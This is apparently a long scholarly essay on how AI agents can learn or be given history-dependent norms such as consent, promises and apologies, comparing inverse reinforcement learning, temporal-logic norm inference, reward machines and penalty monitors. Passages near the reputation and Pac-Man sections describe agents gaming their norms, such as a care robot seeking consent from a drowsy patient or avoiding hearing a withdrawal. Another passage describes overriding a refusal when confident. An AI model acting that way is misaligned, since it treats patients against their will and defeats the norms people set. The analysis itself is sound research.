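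The other change is to require the robot to recover after a mistake. A robot that repeats its last action also repeats its last error until the patient speaks again, for an average of five wrong steps. If it slips on one step in a hundred, it acts wrongly 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a robot that remembers the signal. When the patient is silent and the robot gave no care at the last step, the right action now depends on whether the patient had refused care or the robot had wrongly withheld it, so the argument about the corridor applies again.

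The planning program made no mistakes in its 30 runs, which would look the same whether it was following the rule "respect the patient's last word" or the rule "do as you are told, then carry on with whatever you were doing". Nobody would call the second rule a norm of consent, but no learner could rule it out from these demonstrations.

### Inferring the norm instead of the reward

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer what they call norm inference, which means finding a logical formula that explains the demonstrations. In linear temporal logic, the consent norm is

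□((consent → (○care U withdrawal)) ∧ (withdrawal → (¬○care U consent)))

Here "consent" and "withdrawal" are signals at the present step, and "care" means that the robot gave care at the previous step. So ○care, "care holds next", means that the robot gives care now. In words, once the patient consents, the robot gives care at every step until the patient withdraws consent, and then gives none until the patient consents again.

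The state may include the memory because "care" had to be written in this way. Formulas of this logic describe states, so a norm about actions needs states that record actions. That record turned out to be enough for the robot to follow the norm.

The formula also differs from the norm as Kasenberg and colleagues describe it in prose. It has no effect until the first signal, so a robot that starts treating a patient who has never said a word complies with it. The operator U, as they define it, also requires the later event to happen eventually. If a patient consents and stays happy with the care forever, the formula is false whatever the robot does. This second problem is harmless in the simulation, where the patient is bound to withdraw consent eventually. Even experts made these mistakes, but anybody can find them by reading the explicit norm, which would be much harder with six learned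 numbers.

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) provides the method for inferring formulas. The method first turns a candidate formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the history step by step. For the consent norm, the automaton mainly has to track which signal came last. The program then pairs each state of the world with each state of the automaton. A stationary policy is enough for these product states, because the automaton's state holds whatever the formula needs from the past. A product state is therefore an augmented state in which the norm determines what is recorded.

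Kasenberg and Scheutz then measure how badly behaviour violates the formula. They count the fewest steps that one would have to skip for the rest of the sequence to satisfy it, with later steps counting for less. This "violation cost" distinguishes a single lapse from constant disobedience, which a yes-or-no test would not. For example, if a bed rail must always be up but is down at steps 3 and 7, a discount factor γ of 0.9 gives a violation cost of 0.9³ + 0.9⁷, or about 1.21. A rail that is never up gives 10. The measure reflects how long a breach lasts and when it happens, but not how much harm it does.

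A good candidate formula has a much lower violation cost for the demonstrator than for an agent acting at random. A formula that is true of everything scores nothing, because random behaviour satisfies it too. The program also favours short formulas, and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both fit and length. It searches by genetic programming, recombining and mutating formulas over many generations.

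Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this in two small worlds. In one, an agent can try to reach a good state but succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. The demonstrator kept trying and mostly failed. When the program scored the states that occurred, 18 of 20 searches returned only a formula that nothing can satisfy. When it scored the demonstrator's actions, all 20 returned the right formula, "always good". The method can thus learn from what someone is trying to do, which the 2017 critique listed among the things people evaluate.

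The other world had a vacuum cleaner with a limited battery, and its norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. None of the 20 searches returned that norm. They all returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always clean eventually", which are shorter. Kasenberg and Scheutz reply that "the room is always clean" arguably describes the robot better, since it leads to identical behaviour. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but it is a different norm, because a robot whose owner cleans the room for it would satisfy it without vacuuming. Searches that scored actions took about nine hours each on average, in a world of 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that ordinary reward functions could express both norms, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find them faster.

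The consent formula has 15 symbols, three times as many as the vacuuming norm, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. In the 2018 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference could find the consent norm in principle but would take a long time in practice, and they report no run that found it. They mention a faster search, but it only handles specifications whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps, which excludes consent that can remain in force for any length of time. The comparison is therefore uneven, because inverse reinforcement learning had to learn from the demonstrations and failed, while the formula that generated them was written by hand.

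They did run norm inference in the opposite situation, where the demonstrator pursues a reward and follows no norm. They made 50 four-by-four grid worlds, gave every cell a random reward, and had an agent demonstrate the optimal policy in 30 runs of 30 steps. Its moves went astray one time in five. The program then inferred norms from these runs, and a second agent obeyed them. In many cases the second agent earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

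Kasenberg and colleagues see this as a reason to favour norm inference. If the demonstrator follows a norm with a long memory, a Markov reward may miss it, and if there is no norm, inferring one does little damage. They appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, whether or not it has any. The strategy is sensible for prediction, but the grid worlds probably make it look easy, since an agent whose rewards never change will often head for one good cell and stay near it, which a short formula can describe. The program also found "norms" where the agent only preferred certain cells, and a robot that cited one of these to justify its conduct would be mistaken.

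### "Add it to the state"

Kasenberg and colleagues expected defenders of inverse reinforcement learning to say that the designer should simply add the patient's current consent to the state. They answer that this requires one of three assumptions:

- the designers foresee which facts about the past will matter;
- the state includes everything that could possibly matter, which in the end means the whole history;
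- the agent has some way to change its own state description when it learns a new norm.

They object to the whole history for the same reason as in the 2017 paper. On foresight, they now write that knowing which parts of the past a norm depends on is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm".

That objection is too strong. A designer can store the last thing each patient said without knowing how the robot should respond. The robot might have to obey, call a nurse, or ask again if the patient has a fever, and demonstrations could show which. Many norms depend on the same few records, such as who came first, who owns what and who agreed to what, so a designer could include these without having a particular norm in mind. The objection is stronger for norms that nobody expected. A hospital might have a custom that the nurse who admitted a patient breaks bad news to the family, and a robot whose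 state doesn't record who admitted each patient could not learn it.

Kasenberg and colleagues accept that an agent could learn its own state description, and point out that norm inference does this, because each candidate formula brings its own automaton. They grant that other methods might do it as well. A recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, could learn to store the patient's last signal in those numbers. But nobody could easily read them, and for ethical uses Kasenberg and colleagues think that this may rule such networks out. (A language model does something similar when it keeps the earlier conversation in its input.)

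They also concede that norm inference needs a list of propositions to build formulas from, and "the patient consents" was on the list from the start. Somebody had already decided that consent matters and what counts as giving it. In a real ward, much of the difficulty is in deciding whether a nod counts, or a yes from a patient who is half asleep. So the designers of a norm learner still have to choose its propositions, even though they don't have to choose what it remembers. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on ready-made features in the same way.

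### Rewards with a memory of their own

Another option is to leave the state unchanged and put the memory in the reward, as in the petrol station example. A reward machine has a finite set of nodes and starts in one of them. At each step it reads a label describing what has just happened, gives a reward that depends on the current node and the label, and moves to the next node. *FORM* (2025) describes the machine's node as an external memory for the agent.

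Two nodes are enough to represent consent. The machine starts in "no consent", moves to "consent" when the patient says yes, and moves back when the patient says no. In "consent" it gives a reward of 1 for care and 0 for neglect, and in "no consent" it gives a reward of 1 for leaving the patient alone. The agent observes both the current node and the state of the world. Only eight of the twelve combinations of six states and two nodes can occur, so learning to act in them is easy. A robot that fails to give care after the patient consents now resumes care at once, because the machine keeps rewarding care until the patient says no.

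The agent still maximises a sum of numbers, and a defender of reward learning can fairly claim success because the reward expresses the norm even in the harder version of the example. A defender of explicit norms can reply that the two nodes and the arrows between them amount to an explicit norm. Both seem right, since a person can inspect the machine's structure, and the numbers attached to it are what an ordinary learning algorithm needs.

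But someone still has to supply the reward machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that early work assumed the machine was given, and that several methods for learning it fail when the observed rewards are noisy. An observer of the care robot has even less to learn from, because it sees no rewards at all.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, address that case. Their program is given a model of how the world works, the label of each state, and the demonstrator's behaviour after different histories, but not the rewards or the nodes. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The program collects such pairs and passes them as constraints to a logic solver, which searches for a machine that satisfies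 them all. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories up to a certain finite length are enough to recover the machine, except for differences that never show in behaviour.

This test, applied to the 2018 demonstrations, confirms that the example needs no memory. After the first signal, the planning program always does the same thing in the same state, so there are no such pairs and a machine with one node is enough. Shehab and colleagues, however, assume a demonstrator who favours good actions without always choosing them. Such a demonstrator would sometimes neglect a consenting patient for a step and then usually resume care. After a refusal, it would usually continue to give no care. In both cases the state shows silence and no care at the last step, but the demonstrator then behaves differently, so its occasional mistakes allow an observer to detect the second node.

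### Learning what to remember

The 2025 method still needs someone to label the states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop this requirement and learn the labels together with the machine. They prove that histories of length

(number of world states) × (maximum number of nodes)²

contain all the information there is. The six-state consent world with two nodes would need histories of at most 24 steps.

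They tested the method on a grid of 16 cells. In one task, a robot had to repeatedly collect goods in one corner and deliver them to another while avoiding a danger zone. In the other, it had to patrol four rooms in a fixed order. From histories of up to nine steps, the program recovered the right machine and the right grouping of the cells in both tasks. The formula would have required 256 steps to guarantee this for the patrol, which has four nodes, so the bound can be very cautious.

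Even so, the patrol produced about 414 million pairs of histories with different behaviour, which took up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore let the program choose which histories to ask about. It looks for two that about half of the surviving candidates treat as equivalent, then checks how the demonstrator behaves after each. If the behaviour differs, the program eliminates those candidates. This cut the number of pairs to about 292,000 and the running time from two hours to one. A human learner does something similar by asking, "Would you still do that if she had said no this morning?"

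These results answer part of the objection from 2018. A program can learn from behaviour what it has to remember, without anybody telling it the norm or naming the relevant facts. But the results assume that the program knows how likely the demonstrator is to take each action after every history, rather than just having some recordings, and that it has an upper limit on the number of nodes. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundation rather than a practical solution, and leave richer settings and limited data for later. *FORM* also says that learning reward machines soon becomes infeasible as the number of nodes or observable events grows.

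The program also doesn't name the nodes and labels it recovers. Its 12 solutions for the delivery task differed only in how they numbered the nodes and labels, as did its 36 solutions for the patrol. In the consent world, such a program might recover the rule that the robot must distinguish condition 1 from condition 2 without identifying condition 2 as consent. A patient who asks the robot why it stopped needs an explanation that mentions consent.

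Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an agent may need memory. It may be unable to observe everything that matters now, so it needs past observations to infer the rest, or the task itself may depend on what has already happened, as the patrol does. Consent can be understood in both ways. If the robot ought to do what the patient currently wants, the last signal is evidence about a hidden wish, as is a grimace or a long silence. If the robot ought to act on what the patient has authorised, the last signal decides the matter, and the robot may not override a refusal because it believes the patient has changed their mind. The 2018 simulation cannot distinguish these two readings, because its patient's wishes change only when there is a signal. In a hospital, what patients want often differs from what they have authorised, and a robot that learns to follow the first when it should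 follow the second will treat people against their stated will whenever it is confident enough about what they want.

### Reputation as a summary of the past

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) instead track how well the agent has behaved in *HAVA*, by adding a reputation between 0 and 1 to the state. The agent cannot take actions that violate one set of norms, which they expect to cover law and safety. A second set, learned from data, covers social norms that the agent can break. Breaking one lowers its reputation at once, and the reputation recovers gradually while the agent behaves well. As its reputation falls, rewards for the task shrink in proportion and losses grow.

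In their small example, a robot earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step on the way. Walking on the lawn is legal but antisocial. The value of each route depends on how many steps of good behaviour it takes to restore a ruined reputation:

| Steps to recover | Worst route over the lawn | Milder route over the lawn | Route around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
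| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If forgiveness is quick, the robot tramples the grass and regains its good reputation by the time it collects the reward. Walking around the grass is better only when recovery takes nine steps or more. Varys and colleagues suggest slowing forgiveness until the desired route is the best option, which requires the designer to know the desired route.

They also simulated a car at a junction. With rules alone, the car drove safely but accelerated abruptly, and it crossed in about 150 time steps, compared with 217 to 225 for the simulated human drivers. With learned norms alone, it crossed without giving way. With both, and with slow forgiveness, it took about 225 steps, and its behaviour did not differ significantly from the drivers' in a statistical test. Varys and colleagues include passing such a test in their definition of alignment. This is a weak standard because almost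 any driver would pass if the sample were small enough.

The reward in this method depends on history, but it would not help the care robot, because in both sets of norms, whether an action is acceptable depends only on the present state. The reputation records that the agent broke a norm, but not the earlier events that make an action a breach. A reputation of 0.3 would show that the care robot had recently done something wrong, but not whether the patient had consented.

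Research on cooperation uses richer kinds of reputation. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) distinguishes norms under which a person's reputation depends only on their own actions from norms that also take account of the other party's reputation, so that refusing to help a known cheat need not count against anyone. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), simulated agents develop such norms themselves by learning both how to update each other's reputations and how to act on them. Ten agents who could all interact with each other converged on one norm, but in a network where a few agents had most of the connections, those agents behaved differently from the ones at the edges. The agents learn what to remember about each other by pursuing their own rewards, not by observing a community that already has a norm.

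Once a record of the past affects the reward, an agent may try to influence the record. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for agents that game their norms instead of keeping to their purpose. The patient in the 2018 simulation speaks with the same probability whatever the robot does, so the problem cannot arise there. But if a robot receives more reward for giving care than for standing idle, it has a reason to ask for consent when the patient is drowsy, and to be out of earshot when the patient might withdraw it. It could do both while still obeying, at every step, the last signal it received.

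## A broken promise and the duty to make amends

If you promise to help a friend move house, you owe her something that you don't owe a stranger who needs the same help. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), sorted duties by what they rest on. Duties of fidelity (keeping promises) and reparation (making up for a wrong) rest on the agent's own past acts, and duties of gratitude rest on the past acts of others. Duties of beneficence rest only on the fact that there are people whose lives the agent could improve.

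Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone you had promised nothing. He denied that the extra unit makes it your duty to break the promise. But he didn't think promises were absolute. He thought you may miss a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident, but should then make it up to the person you let down.

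Robert Nozick drew a similar contrast for the distribution of wealth in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution is just depends only on its pattern, such as how equal it is, while under a historical principle it depends on how people came to have what they have. If two towns have the same distribution, but the rich in one of them stole their money, only a historical principle distinguishes between the towns. Many philosophers reject Nozick's theory of property, but the contrast doesn't depend on it.

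The waiter's turn and the patient's consent were historical in this sense. A promise adds a complication, because the relevant past can include the agent's own wrongdoing. A care robot that has failed to follow what the patient last said only needs to start following it again. But if you broke your promise and left your friend alone with her boxes, you owe her an apology as well as normal behaviour from then on. An obligation that applies only once another has been broken is called a contrary-to-duty obligation, and logicians have found this kind surprisingly hard to express formally.

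### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed why, with four sentences:

1. A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the rest. Standard deontic logic writes O for "it ought to be that". Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, list its axioms, two of which matter here:

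K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → ¬O¬p

With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the four sentences become Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The first two give Ot by axiom K, so he ought to tell them, but the last two give O¬t, so he ought not to. Axiom D rules out having both, so the four harmless-looking sentences lead to a contradiction.

Rewriting the second or third sentence can remove the contradiction, but it makes the rewritten sentence redundant, which it plainly isn't in English. If the second becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first.

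The two halves of the derivation use different kinds of inference. One, which Gupta and colleagues call deontic detachment, derives a duty from another duty. He ought to go, and those who go ought to tell, so he ought to tell. The other, factual detachment, derives a duty from the fact that he isn't going. The first describes what he would do if he did everything right, and the second describes what he should do given that he won't. Standard deontic logic uses the same operator, O, for both.

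One response is to give each obligation a time. Until Saturday noon, he ought to go and to tell them he is coming. Once it is too late to go, those duties lapse and a duty to apologise begins. This suits a broken promise, because the apology comes after the breach. It suits Chisholm's own case less well, because the man would announce his visit beforehand, while he could still go. Other contrary-to-duty obligations apply during the breach. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. A driver must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind, but if the car behind is closer than that, the driver should slow down to leave more room in front.

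Another response makes the obligations conditional. Given that he goes, he ought to tell them, and given that he doesn't, he ought not to. These don't clash because they apply in different contexts. But the logic then needs rules for carrying obligations from one context to another, and these rules create new problems. José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a series of such systems between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found that the latest one still leads to an odd conclusion.

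His example is a student whose grade could be A, B, C or D. Given that it is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. The system's rules then allow these steps:

- What is obligatory in a context depends only on the outcomes possible there, so in both contexts the grade ought to be "A or C".
- What is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory when they are combined, so given any of the four grades, it ought to be "A or C".
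- An obligation survives when the context narrows, as long as it can still be met, so given B, C or D, it still ought to be "A or C", which now means C.

A student who has missed an A therefore ought to get a C rather than a B. The same steps apply if we replace the grades with keeping a promise, apologising in person, sending a note, and saying nothing. They imply that someone who has broken a promise ought to send a note rather than apologise in person.

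Kjos-Hanssen also proves that the strongest version of the 1997 system allows at most one forbidden outcome, so it cannot treat a breach followed by an apology as bad and a breach followed by silence as worse. He quotes the legal theorist Jaap Hage, who thought that people were trying to use one logic both to describe the ideal and to work out what to do in the real world, and that this could not be done.

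A reward function has an advantage here. It can give 0 for keeping the promise, −11 for breaking it and apologising, and −14 for breaking it and saying nothing. These numbers only rank the three outcomes, so there is no contradiction. But the agent, or something attached to it, still has to recognise that the promise has been broken.

### Whether temporal logic can state an obligation

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) argues that linear temporal logic, which seems the natural tool for this, may misrepresent what an obligation is. Its example is an invented privacy law with three sections. An organisation must not collect personal information without a court order. If it collects the information without one, destroying the information before looking at it is a defence. An organisation must not collect medical information unless it is permitted to collect personal information.

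Suppose an organisation collects personal and medical information without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. Governatori put this case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all said that collecting the medical information was illegal. Destroying the personal information gives the organisation a defence for having collected it, but the organisation never had permission to do so.

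To write the law in temporal logic, he translated "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens". These translations fit together because "permitted" means "not forbidden", just as "eventually happens" means "it is not the case that it never happens". The section on medical information then becomes "if the organisation never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The organisation in the example did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the formula is true. The organisation's conduct also satisfies every other formula in the translation, even though it was illegal.

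Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that this shows only that the translation is bad. Being permitted to do something doesn't mean that you will eventually do it. They used the logic to sort histories instead. With C for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information, a history violates the law if

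◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

The first formula picks out violations, the histories in which the organisation at some point has no court order and either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The second picks out the fully compliant histories. The third picks out the weakly compliant ones, in which the organisation makes up for every illegal collection of personal information and never illegally collects medical information. Every history falls into exactly one of these three classes, and Governatori's example is a violation.

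This reply succeeds for checking conduct. Governatori had already conceded that only one translation failed. He added that writing formulas to fit histories already known to be legal or illegal would be useless, since people would first have to do the legal reasoning themselves. Alechina and colleagues did some of that reasoning when they replaced "unless permitted to collect personal information" with "unless there is a court order". If parliament later allowed organisations to collect personal information with the person's consent, the effect of the original section on medical information would change automatically, but somebody would have to rewrite the formula by hand.

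Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set a time limit for destroying the information. Without one, an organisation could put it off forever and never clearly be in breach. The same problem arises when somebody owes an apology "eventually".

### Penalties for breaches

Once a formula can identify violations, designers can attach a penalty to them. This method descends from the restraining bolt, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. Their version gives the agent an extra reward whenever its history satisfies a formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that this approach goes wrong for conditional norms in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024).

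Suppose a rule says that a car must stop if pedestrians are waiting to cross. A car on an empty road satisfies the rule because the "if" part is false. If the car earns a reward for each step at which it satisfies the rule, it gains by staying on the empty road.

Neufeld and colleagues worked out a case in which no reward of this kind succeeds. A merchant can collect ore and wood and sell them at a market, but a norm forbids taking wood. Bandits attack the merchant on the way. It can fight them and move on, or keep making hopeless attempts to escape, which prolongs the journey and so earns more rewards for not taking wood. With γ at 0.9, the reward must be above about 103 per step to keep the merchant from taking wood, but any reward above about 60 makes it prefer the escape attempts to fighting.

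They therefore turned the method round, so that the agent pays for violations and earns nothing for compliance. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction. It works like this:

1. The designer writes a formula for the violation of each norm. If the norm requires α whenever β holds, the formula is ◇(β ∧ ¬α).
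2. A program turns the formula into an automaton that monitors the history, as in the care robot's case, and adds the automaton's state to the agent's own.
3. Whenever the monitor detects a violation, it subtracts a fixed penalty from the agent's reward.
4. The monitor then resets, so that it can detect the next violation.

The reset matters because "eventually, a violation" stays true forever once it becomes true. Without the reset, an agent that had broken the norm once would keep being penalised whatever it did, so it would have no reason to comply again. For norms that require something to hold continuously until a deadline, the monitor goes back only one stage, so the agent is penalised for every step at which the breach continues.

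Keeping the norms separate makes contrary-to-duty obligations possible. Suppose a designer combined them in one formula, "never break a promise, and whenever you break one, apologise next". The second part applies only after a promise is broken, when the formula has already been violated, so the formula is equivalent to "never break a promise". An agent trained only to satisfy it would have no reason to apologise. If each norm has its own monitor and penalty, the agent has a reason to apologise after breaking a promise, because failing to do so incurs a second penalty.

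Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a larger map for the merchant. One norm forbids entering dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5. If bandits attack the merchant there, the contrary-to-duty norm requires it to hand over its goods instead of fighting, with a penalty of 120 for refusing. The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area and lets it choose whether to enter a second. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second, although the route through the second offered more to collect.

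In another test, the merchant was allowed to take wood only if it was carrying none. Taking wood brought a penalty of 100, and taking it while carrying none also brought a reward of 100, which cancelled the penalty. The merchant took wood exactly once. In the last test, it had to reach the market before sunset or lose 50, and it chose a shorter, less profitable route.

These are demonstrations in a small game, and the contrary-to-duty case is easier than a broken promise because the merchant's present state and action show whether it is in a dangerous area, under attack and refusing to unload. The monitors therefore don't need to store any history, and an ordinary Markov reward would work just as well.

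Agents can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz discusses a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange one next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns points, so a reward-maximising player has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Under the test Alcaraz proposes, an agent that itself brought about the exception must have done so on the way to a legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise. The merchant's wood rule has a similar loophole, since a merchant that dropped its wood could lawfully take more. The norm itself doesn't prevent this, although the game penalises unloading anywhere except at the market.

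### A promise worth breaking

For a case that needs memory, suppose an agent has promised to help a friend on Saturday and then receives a better offer. Breaking the promise gains 12, and the first monitor charges a penalty w for the breach. The second monitor then moves from "nothing owed" to "apology owed". At the next step, the agent can apologise, which is unpleasant and costs 1, or stay silent, which costs a penalty of 4. Without discounting, the totals for w = 10 are:

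| Plan | Gain | Breach | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break it and apologise | 12 | −10 | −1 | 1 |
| Break it and stay silent | 12 | −10 | −4 | −2 |

Unless w exceeds 11, the agent breaks the promise and apologises. Once it has broken the promise, it apologises whatever the value of w, because it has already incurred w and now compares only 1 with 4. A reward with a memory can therefore express both the duty to keep the promise and the duty to apologise for breaking it.

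Raising the penalty for silence from 4 to 400 gives the agent no further reason to keep its promise, because it can avoid the penalty by apologising, which lowers its reward by only 1. Making the apology more unpleasant does deter it from breaking the promise. If apologising lowered its reward by 3, any w above 9 would be enough.

The designer also has to decide how much an apology repairs. Governatori distinguishes contrary-to-duty obligations in general from compensatory ones, in which making amends restores legality, as destroying the data did in his privacy law example. If apologising cancelled the penalty for the breach, breaking the promise would be worth 12 − 1 = 11 however large w was, and the agent would break every promise on these terms. Cancelling the penalty in this way can work for library fines, but it would damage most friendships.

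### Sanction or price

With w at 10, the agent breaks the promise, losing 11 to gain 12. This looks more like a purchase than like wrongdoing followed by regret. A price is charged for a permitted act and a sanction is imposed for a forbidden one, but both enter the agent's total only as negative numbers. Raising w to 20 doesn't turn a price into a sanction, since the agent would still break the promise for an offer worth 22.

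People treat the two differently, as Gneezy and Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay on. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary describes ten private centres in Haifa, six that introduced a fine and four controls. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 draft describes four weeks of counting late arrivals, then twelve weeks with the fine. A summary by the consultancy Zviran, which lists 11 centres, gives the fine as 10 shekels for being more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose from about eight a week per centre to about twice that, and didn't come back down after the centres dropped the fine.

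Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents didn't originally know what would happen if they came late, and that the fine let them infer that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues explain it a little differently. They say the fine turned the extra care into a commodity, so parents stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teacher. Either explanation would account for the effect outlasting the fine. The sample was small, about ten centres in one city, and the fine was low, so the study doesn't show that a heavy fine would have failed.

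An agent that maximises a fixed reward cannot react as these parents did. If a designer adds a penalty for an act and changes nothing else, the agent will do it no more often than before, counting later acts for less in line with the agent's discount rate. The agent has no respect for the norm that a penalty could displace.

This protects the designer of a restraining bolt, but it's a problem for anyone who wants to learn norms by watching people. Suppose a machine had observed the parents for the first four weeks and inferred how much they disliked being late. If it then added the 10-shekel fine to that estimate, it would have predicted fewer late arrivals. It would also have predicted the same behaviour before the fine and after its removal, since the rules were the same in both periods. Yet parents were late about twice as often after the fine was removed as before it was introduced.

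A defender of penalties can answer that breaking a promise and apologising is sometimes right. Ross would say this of someone who missed an appointment because they stopped to help at an accident. The agent with w = 10 has behaved well if the 12 stands for a life saved and badly if it stands for a nicer lunch, but the arithmetic is the same in both cases. The designer can weight lives and lunches differently in the reward, which may be enough for conduct but isn't enough for an apology. If the agent had already planned its apology when it weighed up breaking the promise, its friend would have good reason not to believe that it was sorry.

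### Ranking the norms

In the 2024 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), the same three researchers let the designer rank the norms and compute the penalties from the ranking. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent has several rewards at once, and make violating each norm as rarely as possible a separate objective. The program takes the policies that do best on the highest-ranked norm, keeps those among them that do best on the second, and so on. It then looks for the smallest penalties that make one of the remaining policies optimal.

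Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, and that every policy that is optimal under the computed penalties respects the ranking. If the norms never conflict, a fully compliant policy minimises the expected number of violations of each norm, with later violations counting for less. This is compatible with the earlier result that no single Markov reward can express strict priority. That result concerned the order of all policies, while here the penalties only have to place the best policy first, in one particular environment. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent whose training stopped before it reached an optimal policy.

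Another experiment with the merchant used two conflicting norms. The higher-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the lower-ranked one was to stay out of dangerous areas, but the only route to the market crossed a dangerous area. With only the lower-ranked norm in force, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the dangerous area on the route and avoided another that it didn't need to enter.

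The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm has the larger penalty. This is probably because the merchant profits from reaching the market anyway, so a small penalty is enough, whereas a tempting supply of goods lies beyond the second dangerous area. The penalties measure what it takes to outweigh temptation on this map. Anyone who inferred the norms' importance from them would get the order wrong, but the ranking itself can be inspected directly.

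The program found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough for the contrary-to-duty norms of 2024. They produced the same behaviour as the hand-chosen penalties of 5 and 120. In a third test, permission to take wood while carrying none came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree and took wood only from the second. It didn't need retraining, because it learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm and can ignore an estimate until its norm applies.

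For a small grid, computing the penalties for the conflicting norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states. The calculation also extends value iteration, which normally requires known transition probabilities, so the designer seems to need a model of the environment even though the agent is supposed to learn without one. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation takes a lot of computing resources and that their form of learning doesn't suit complex environments.

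In all these experiments the designers supplied the norms, the violation formulas, the labels such as "dangerous" and, in 2025, the ranking. The agent learned only how to act under them. An experiment in *NormGym* (2026) suggests how much that help matters. Its agents had to complete a task under an unstated norm, although they could see public signals of sanctions. On a familiar layout, two kinds of neural network trained without penalties completed the task 100 and 98.3 percent of the time, but they completed it while obeying the norm only 6.7 and 8.7 percent of the time. With a penalty of 20 for each violation and 5 for each collision, the rates of completion while obeying the norm rose only to 8.0 and 12.7 percent, and overall completion fell to 10.7 and 16.0 percent. The agents often waited, which may explain the fall.

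Learning the norms of promising from observation would be harder still, because the duty to apologise affects behaviour only after somebody has done wrong. A machine that watched a hundred scrupulous people for a year might never see a broken promise, in which case it would learn nothing about what to do after one. If it watched less scrupulous people, it would see some apologise and others keep quiet, and would have to work out whether those who apologised did so because they had a duty to or only because they hoped to be invited again.

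## The last apple: judging a choice by its alternatives

Arnold and colleagues' other complaint concerned alternatives. People judge an act partly by what else the agent could have done. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left. She would like it but takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

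Suppose a reward function gives one number to taking an apple and another to taking nothing. Her choice from the basket with one apple requires

R(nothing) > R(apple)

and her choice from the basket with two requires

R(apple) > R(nothing)

No pair of numbers can do both. Economists use the term "menu dependence" when the ranking of two options depends on which other options are available.

The guest also breaks a consistency condition that Sen had labelled α in earlier work. Under this condition, if you choose something from a menu, you should still choose it when options you didn't choose are removed. When the guest can take either of two apples or nothing, she takes an apple, but if the other apple is removed, she takes nothing.

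Sen did not fault her. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to infer a norm from behaviour, because on Sen's view the observer needs some idea of the norm to make sense of the behaviour.

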